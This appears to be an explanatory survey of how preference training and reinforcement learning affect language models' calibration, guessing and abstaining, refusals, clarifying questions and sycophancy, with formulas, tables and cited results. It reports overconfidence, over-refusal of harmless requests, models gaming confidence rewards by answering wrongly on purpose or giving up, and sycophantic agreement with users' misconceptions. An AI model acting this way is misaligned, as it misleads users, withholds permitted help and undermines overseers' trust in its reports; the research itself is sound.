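The best-known evidence about policies comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises the finding as showing that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF harm this calibration even when they improve accuracy.

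In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using the MMLU examination. They tested each post-trained model twice, once with plain text, as for the base model, and once in the chat format that users encounter. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

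| Version | Token probabilities | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and roughly tripled the error in token probabilities. The error in stated percentages is high partly because the researchers asked for a percentage on each of the four options in turn. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that gives every option a high percentage scores very badly.

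Pretraining should produce calibrated token probabilities. If a base model gives 70% of its probability to one answer on questions where that answer is correct only 60% of the time, it could lower its training loss by moving some probability to the other answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining removes such errors whenever the correction is easy to learn. They sampled many replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, but post-trained models were not reliably so.

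Nothing in the RLHF objective keeps a model's confidence matched to its accuracy. Suppose a reference policy gives its most likely answer 70% of the time and is right in 70% of such cases. If the reward model scores that answer 1 point above the alternatives, then by the odds formula a policy trained with β = 0.5 gives it 94.5% of the time. The answer is still correct in only 70% of cases, so the policy's token probabilities are now overconfident. This can happen without any bias against hedging if the reward model tends to score the reference policy's most likely answers higher.

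It is harder to tell how much of the measured change comes from preferences, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how closely models' repeated answers matched a distribution they were supposed to sample from. The post-trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models all did worse than their base versions, and the Mistral model's developers mention only supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. In the OLMo 2 family, the mismatch grew at every stage of post-training. In a different line of Mistral models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the version trained with DPO was less well calibrated than the base and supervised fine-tuned versions. Preference training therefore seems to add to an effect that begins with supervised fine-tuning.

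Post-training can also make confidence depend on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version. The base model was well calibrated on individual phrasings, while the chat model's answers varied more between paraphrases. A chat model can therefore assign nearly all of its probability to one answer, then to a different answer when the user rephrases the question.

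### Confidence in words

Zhou and colleagues found that, when prompted to state their confidence, the base and supervised GPT-3 models they tested produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF version did the reverse. This shift fits the usual explanation. Across nine chat models from 2023, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

Leng and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they trained policies from known starting points and measured the policies' stated confidence scores. They report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama 3 8B it mostly improved. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the 12 settings, which covered six datasets and two prompt styles. For Mistral 7B, ECE mostly rose, but the changes were small.

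Accuracy explains the difference. A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most the ECE, and does so by exactly the ECE if the model is overconfident in every bin. Adding accuracy and ECE therefore gives an estimate of average confidence. For Llama 3 8B, this sum rose in all 12 settings, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. The policy had become slightly more confident, but in most settings its accuracy had risen by more.

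A third policy in the same study shows the effect of the reward model's bias when it acts directly on stated confidence scores. A quarter of this policy's single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, and the unmodified reward model scored the answers with their confidence attached. In the ordinary run, no training prompt asked for a confidence score. The results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, were as follows.

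| Llama 3 8B, direct answers | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | nearly 100% | 0.51 |

When the policy could earn reward by claiming high confidence, it did so almost every time, as the covariance rule predicts, and its scores no longer gave any information about which answers were correct. The experiment supports the claim that a biased reward model can make a policy overconfident. It also suggests why ordinary preference training might change stated confidence only slightly, since a preference for high scores has little effect when the policy's training answers contain no scores.

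Rewards that don't come from human preferences can also have this effect. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make many questions hard to answer. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an estimate of average confidence, which rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a justified answer, and it doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

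That model's two kinds of confidence also differed in how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, while the average probability of the words in its answer had an AUROC of 0.72.

The calibration of a model's token probabilities can worsen while that of its stated percentages improves. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues switched the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B from plain text to the chat format, the expected calibration error (ECE) of its token probabilities rose from 0.118 to 0.167, while the ECE of its stated percentages fell from 0.649 to 0.513. In a further experiment, models were more confident in an answer that appeared as their own reply than in the same answer from a user. The difference averaged 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Presenting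 the model's answer as if the user had proposed it therefore reduced overconfidence without retraining.

### Correcting the reward for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to RLHF. One retrains the reward model on answers with added confidence scores. It learns to prefer the high score when raters had chosen the answer and the low score when they had rejected it. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during PPO. If $\hat r$ is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ a running average of such scores, and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the policy receives

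$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

The adjusted reward uses high confidence to raise the reward of an answer that scores above average and lower the reward of one that scores below. On CommonsenseQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy rose by less than a point in both cases, and scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

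The gains came mainly from lower confidence overall. The AUROC on CommonsenseQA was 0.56 with the retrained reward model and 0.58 with the adjusted reward, compared with 0.58 for ordinary PPO, so stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than before. On school mathematics problems that the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, about one answer in ten was right, and the ECE remained above 0.80 with either change.

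The adjusted reward is linear in $s$, so it cannot train a policy to state intermediate probabilities. The policy earns the most by stating complete confidence when an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, and no confidence when it is slightly below. Both methods also use the rater's choice or the reward model's score to determine whether an answer deserves confidence. If raters tend to choose a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy learns to state high confidence in it.

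### Rewards that score confidence

If developers can check the answers, they can reward honest confidence directly. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and receives

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The second term is the Brier score, the squared error long used to judge weather forecasts.

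To see what this reward encourages, suppose that the answer has probability $p$ of being correct. A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and an incorrect one earns $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The squared difference is zero only when $q = p$, so the model's average reward is highest, at $p^2$, when it states the true probability. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, and only 0.20 if it states 100%.

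In the HotpotQA experiment, RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the reward based on correctness alone, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On the six other datasets its ECE was 0.21, which is still high but about half the base model's. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward equivalent to RLCR's, $2q - q^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for an incorrect one. Their model's ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its errors that they classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

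All of this depends on knowing $z$ for every training question. HotpotQA includes reference answers, but tasks for which developers still rely on preferences, such as writing a letter of condolence, have none.

### How models game a confidence reward

A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Whether this earns more than an honest attempt depends on how the reward balances correctness against calibration. The table shows the expected reward under three rules for an honest attempt, in which the model states its true probability of being correct. The deliberate mistake earns 0 under all three.

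| Chance of being correct | RLCR | RLCR with the squared error doubled | Squared error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.24 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Under RLCR, an honest attempt always earns more in expectation than a deliberate mistake. If the developers double the squared-error penalty, an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$, so the model does better to answer wrongly on purpose when $p$ is below one half. With the squared-error penalty alone, an honest attempt does worse than a deliberate mistake unless the model is certain.

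In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models do learn these strategies. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each rule. With the squared error alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. With the doubled penalty, it fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, it was 53% on the easiest questions and 10% on the hardest, compared with 63% and 21% under a reward for correctness alone. The model had mostly stopped trying to answer the questions it was least likely to get right, and some of its replies were simply "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Under RLCR, accuracy on the same questions stayed close to the level reached with the correctness reward.

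A penalty based on the logarithm of the stated probability, a standard alternative to the squared error, also favours honest probabilities. But when Tan and colleagues added it at full strength to a reward for correctness, giving up became the better choice below a 65% chance of success, and accuracy on the easiest HotpotQA questions dropped to 20%. They derive general conditions for a reward that favours both honest confidence and real effort. Some rewards that meet these conditions still penalise a small overstatement of confidence less than an equal understatement. In their experiments, models trained with such rewards tended to be more overconfident than models trained with RLCR's reward.

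Even a sound reward can produce confidence scores of little use. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three recent open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below one half, even though many were wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise. The model still used a few high values but changed how often it used each, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

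The cause lies in how reinforcement learning explores. If a model states the confidence value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the expected update to that value's score in the network is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ the average over all the values the model might state. A model that says "30%" once in a thousand answers gets almost no push towards saying it more often, even on questions where 30% would be exactly right.

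Wang and colleagues add a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and check them. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 that were correct and the answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if not. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 80% for a correct answer and 30% for an incorrect one. They then train on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, and use only the correct answers to teach reasoning. In tests with five confidence rewards on 16 benchmarks, the extra round improved calibration and how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, while accuracy stayed about the same.

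## Guessing, abstaining, refusing and asking

A policy that can't answer a question well still has to reply. It can guess, abstain by saying that it doesn't know, or ask the user for more information. If the request looks improper, it can refuse. Optimisation makes the kinds of reply that receive higher average rewards more common, so these averages shape how the trained model responds to hard questions.

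### When a guess earns more than "I don't know"

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's best guess is correct, and let $R_c$, $R_w$ and $R_a$ be the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Guessing has the higher expected reward when

$$p\,R_c + (1-p)\,R_w > R_a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_c - R_w}$$

This break-even probability depends only on how far up the scale from wrong to correct an abstention lies.

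Kang and colleagues compared two settings of $R_a$ in a reinforcement learning experiment. In both, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a guess averaged $5p - 3$ points. The first setting also gave −3 for abstaining, so a guess could never score lower. The second gave 0, so guessing scored higher on average only when $p$ was above 0.6, the same threshold as for statements in their long answers. A blind guess on a four-option MMLU question averages −1.75 points, which is better than abstaining under the first setting and worse under the second.

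Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on MMLU, adding a fifth option for abstaining, and on TriviaQA, where the policy could reply "I don't know". Under both reward settings, the policies favoured the correct answer on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, policies increasingly guessed at random under the first reward setting and abstained under the second. They give the same explanation for this as for reward models' default scores for unfamiliar answers.

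The starting point probably helped, because the researchers had fine-tuned the policies before PPO to abstain half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. PPO can reinforce only the answers a policy produces, so the same rewards might have little effect on a chat model that almost never says "I don't know".

### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being correct. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option multiple-choice test and has no idea about the rest. It scores 60% if it abstains on those questions and 70% on average if it guesses, but guessing also makes about 30% of its answers wrong.

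Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading that gives no credit for abstaining helps to keep models guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

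Kalai and colleagues also explain why models make up facts before any post-training. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, and no model can recognise an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, that it has had no chance to learn. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many others are missing from it. If a fifth of the birthday facts appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong. This bound weakens as the model becomes less calibrated, so it does not make such errors unavoidable after post-training. For example, a system that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and abstained on all others would never invent a birthday.

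To reduce the incentive to guess, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that existing benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in their instructions, deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and give 0 for an abstention. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Stating the target matters because a cautious model would score better under some penalties and a bold one under others, so a test that left the penalty unstated could not rank them fairly.

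This argument shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much developers' pursuit of benchmark scores shapes their training. The connection is direct when the benchmark's grading rule is also the training reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of training with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where any response without the correct number earns zero, so abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer.

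### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tried to make models more cautious by telling them how their answers would be scored. They told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would earn 1 point for a correct answer, get 0 for abstaining, and lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, answering gives a better expected score than abstaining only when a model is more than 99% confident. The models still typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

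The researchers then built the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The policy earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, so answering breaks even with abstaining when the probability of being correct is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Kang and colleagues' second setting is equivalent to $\lambda = 1.5$. For the main experiment, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. With $\lambda$ between 1 and 5, fewer than 2% of its answers were wrong, and it abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. With $\lambda = 20$, it abstained on everything.

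The same trade-off was milder in a larger Qwen model trained on competition mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of problems, including many it would otherwise have solved. The table gives each model's average score under three penalties, calculated from the reported shares.

| Trained with | Correct | Wrong | Score, errors free | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 10 |
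|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 89% | 11.4% | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| λ = 1 | 88% | 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| λ = 10 | 63% | 2.75% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Across the five penalties in the experiment, the model trained with the matching penalty did best in three cases, and models trained with neighbouring penalties came close in the other two. Developers therefore have to decide how bad a wrong answer is before they train. A single model given the penalty in its prompt adjusted in the right direction, but only weakly.

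The break-even formula treats $p$ as fixed, but $p$ rises as the policy learns. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K with the same form of reward. The model started with 70% accuracy on the problems it answered. When the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, the model should have learned to abstain according to the formula. But its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, and it kept answering 94% of the time. When the threshold was 90%, accuracy reached only about 80%, and the model had stopped answering by step 80. A similar effect may explain why, in Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment with λ = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300.

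Other rewards make abstention worth more on harder questions. *TIAR* (2026) starts from a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It replaces the 0 with a reward that falls from 1 when all the policy's other attempts at the same question fail to −1 when they all succeed. The break-even probability stays at one half, because abstaining and attempting are both still worth 0 on average at that success rate. On either side of it, the difference in reward between the two choices is larger, which should strengthen the push towards the better one.

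A policy can also give an answer and flag it as uncertain. Guo and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A correct answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being correct is below 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but much of that gain may have come from an increase in the share of responses that contained a final answer line, from 59% to nearly 100%.

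### What raters pay for "I don't know"

In RLHF, the reward model infers $R_a$ from comparisons, and nobody sets it directly. The same formula applies to the inferred scores as long as they distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over an abstention 90% of the time, and an abstention over a wrong answer 80% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the abstention then scores 2.20 points below the correct answer and 1.39 above the wrong one, so the break-even probability is 39%.

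If the raters notice only half of the errors and treat the rest as correct answers, they choose the abstention over a wrong answer 80% of the time when they notice the error and 10% of the time when they miss it, or 45% overall. The wrong answer then scores 0.20 points above the abstention, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining at every value of $p$.

If the reward model gives every confident answer to an unfamiliar question the same default score, the expected reward for guessing no longer depends on $p$. The policy then learns to guess if that score is higher than the score for "I don't know", and to abstain if it is lower.

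Raters may also prefer a false answer to an abstention even when they partly recognise that the answer is false. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 adults in the United States each rated 18 replies to general questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Some replies were correct and others deliberately false. In four of the five groups, two or four of the replies said that the AI was unable to answer. These four groups were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then abstentions, though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. If these satisfaction ratings were the reward, a policy would earn more for an answer certain to be false than for an abstention.

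Abstentions without a reason scored about 1.2. Adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the score to 1.9 when abstentions were rare but made no significant difference when they were frequent. Participants' overall ratings of the AI did not differ significantly between groups, whether or not it had abstained. Preference data mostly record judgements of single answers, so they would include the dislike of each abstention but not this overall tolerance. Nahar and colleagues suggest that RLHF could therefore teach models to guess, but they didn't train a model, and their participants rated replies one at a time instead of choosing between them.

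Developers can build comparisons that favour abstention. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open language models and several specialist reward models on pairs of answers that were supposed to rely on supplied documents. Most did only slightly better than chance, and they were worse at recognising when to abstain than at preferring concise answers. The researchers then made new pairs from 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. When they removed the passage containing the answer, a fixed rule ranked any abstention above any attempt. Training on these pairs together with general ones raised accuracy on the legal comparisons by up to 25.6 percentage points. The experiment shows that reward models can learn when to value abstention, but because a language model labelled the answers, it doesn't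 show that ordinary raters would teach them to.

### Refusing harmless requests

Raters can also make a model too ready to decline. In 2022, Anthropic reported that its crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Assistants trained on their choices avoided controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. In later work that year, the company told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

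A reward model can overvalue refusals even if every rater judged correctly. Suppose refusing a harmful request earns $g$ points more than complying, and refusing a harmless one earns $l$ points less. If the reward model can't tell the two apart, and a share $h$ of similar requests in the preference data were harmful, it learns to favour refusal when

$$h > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If wrongly refusing and wrongly answering are equally bad, the reward model learns to favour refusing a type of question when more than half of the examples in its training data were harmful. Researchers who collect this data often ask people to try to provoke bad behaviour, so most of its questions about how to kill something may be malicious. Many ordinary users who ask such questions want to kill weeds or a frozen computer program, but the reward model still applies what it learned from the malicious ones.

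Several benchmarks measure how often models decline requests they should meet. Nahar and colleagues cite two, OR-Bench and XSB. OR-Bench found large differences between model families. On XSB, Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model that also accepts images, fully refused 23.4% of harmless prompts. They also cite a test in which Llama 3.1 405B abstained too often. It had the lowest rate of invented facts in the answers it attempted, but it declined 57% of the questions it should have answered.

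Users dislike having their own requests refused. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena in which replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, against 36% for other replies. If these were simple win probabilities, the difference would be 1.9 points in the Bradley–Terry model. However, the analysis did not adjust for differences between the prompts that models refused and those they answered.

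Kireyev's own study addresses that problem by using the randomness in models' replies. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so he compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. He used public logs of conversations with 15 models, in which the prompts showed at least a slight sign of risky content. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, seven showed a significant drop in how often users continued after a refusal, ranging from 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. Sending another message is an imperfect sign of satisfaction, since some users were probably repeating a request that the model had refused.

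Anthropic's crowdworkers and Arena's visitors had opposite preferences about refusal, perhaps partly because a crowdworker hired to provoke harmful output has no use for the answer, while a visitor to Arena usually wants one. Preference data from either group alone would give a distorted value for refusal.

Ratings from either group may contain little information about which requests a model should refuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated how ethically appropriate chatbots' replies were. The way the chatbot responded, from full compliance to various forms of refusal, explained about 22% of the variation in ratings, while whether the user had good or bad intentions explained 0.04%. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn which style of refusal people like but very little about when a model should refuse.

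### Asking before answering

Some questions are hard to answer only because they are ambiguous. If someone asks about football, a model may know the answer for both the American and the international game but not know which one the user means. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, gave such a question to GPT-4 and Gemini, and each assumed one meaning.

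Researchers suspect that models answer ambiguous questions instead of asking for clarification because of how developers collect preferences. Raters usually judge only the next reply. A clarifying question contains no answer yet, so it looks incomplete beside a full answer, even one that assumes too much. Suppose a question could be about either of two sports, 60% of users mean the first and 40% the second, and the model answers correctly 80% of the time once it knows which. Answering directly about the first sport satisfies 48% of users. Asking first satisfies 80%, but a rater who sees only the first reply can't observe this.

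An extra turn also costs the user some effort. If $m$ is the share of users who mean the most common reading, $a$ the model's accuracy once it knows the reading, and $c$ the cost of the extra turn on the same scale, then asking is better when

$$a - c > m\,a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m < 1 - \frac{c}{a}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.1$, the model should ask unless at least 87.5% of users mean the same thing.

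Zhang and colleagues judge a model's first reply by simulating the rest of the conversation. For each ambiguous question, they created several simulated users, each looking for a different answer that human annotators had given. Every simulated user replied to the clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer. They ranked the possible first replies by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tied, the direct answer won, so the extra turn counted against asking only when there was a tie.

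Compared with ordinary single-turn preferences, this improved the match between the models' answers and the users' intended answers by 4–5% for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The measure counted both missing and wrong answers. A version that could choose whether to ask was also 3% more accurate at deciding when a question needed clarification. GPT-4 played the users. It was given each user's intended answer and replied whenever the clarifying question allowed it to, whereas real users may ignore the question or lose patience.

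Training can also reward a model for naming missing information, without simulating a reply. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses questions that developers have labelled as answerable or unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly identifies the missing information, and any other reply earns 0. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. A model with no chance of answering correctly therefore earns more on average by abstaining only if it is more than 50% sure that the question is unanswerable and can identify what is missing, or more than 77% sure if it can't. If it recognises a question as answerable but doesn't know the answer, guessing still earns more than abstaining.

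## Agreeing with the user and persuading the rater

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that raters favour answers that agree with the user, reward models learn this preference, and optimisation amplifies it. Researchers have found support for each step, but raters' preference for agreement is weak on average, and amplification depends on the prompt, the reward model and the strength of optimisation.

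### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants judged poems and arguments more favourably when users said they liked them, and sometimes dropped correct answers when users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference data.

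"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer an answer. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

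A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of 0.24 in the Bradley–Terry model. If a reward model learned exactly that bias and the answers were otherwise alike, the odds formula implies that training would raise the share of answers that agree with the user from 30% to 41% with β = 0.5, and to 83% with β = 0.1.

Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and Sharma and colleagues' regression did not separate the two cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three datasets, using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On 299 answers also labelled by three people, the model matched the majority label 92% of the time. In the table, the margin is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the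 share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

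When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for warranted agreement. On valid factual claims, for example, the margin was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But Chatbot Arena raters preferred agreement even more strongly when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that, across 1,404 requests for personal advice, preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but did not differ in how they treated the user's framing of the problem.

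Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support a broad claim that raters teach models to flatter. But they trained no model on these comparisons, and they point out that a reward model trained on data full of valid claims could still learn that agreement is good in general. This would be another case of two features occurring together, because an answer that agrees with the user is also correct whenever the user is right.

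### What one company's reward model preferred

Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned helpfulness from human comparisons and harmlessness from a language model's comparisons. They used it to score replies to 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. To make the sycophantic replies convincing, they sampled 4,096 of them for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

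The Claude 2 reward model scored sycophantic replies, which agreed with a user's misconception, higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake higher still, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply above the explanation 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explanation, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so those who preferred the sycophantic reply were not rewarding agreement with their own messages. They may have shared the misconception or found the argument for it persuasive.

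Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When best-of-n sampling used it to choose among up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 began to repeat users' misattributions of poems more often, and its feedback on users' work became more biased. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it.

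Best-of-n could reduce sycophancy but still leave more of it than necessary. When the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers. In a harder test, they told the policy to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

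### From raters' choices to the reward gap

A preference for agreement among raters does not always give agreeing answers a higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it does. For a prompt $x$ that reveals a false belief, let $y_1$ be a random answer from the reference policy that endorses the belief and $y_0$ a random answer that corrects it. Their measure of rater bias is the average log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement:

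$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another equal the first response's score minus the second's. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, $B(x)$ is therefore the average score of endorsements minus the average score of corrections, which is the reward gap. By the covariance rule, weak optimisation then makes endorsements more common when $B(x)$ is positive and less common when it is negative.

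It isn't enough for raters to prefer endorsements in most comparisons, because a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that nine in ten endorsements are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while one in ten is crude flattery and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the endorsement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are

$$0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09$$

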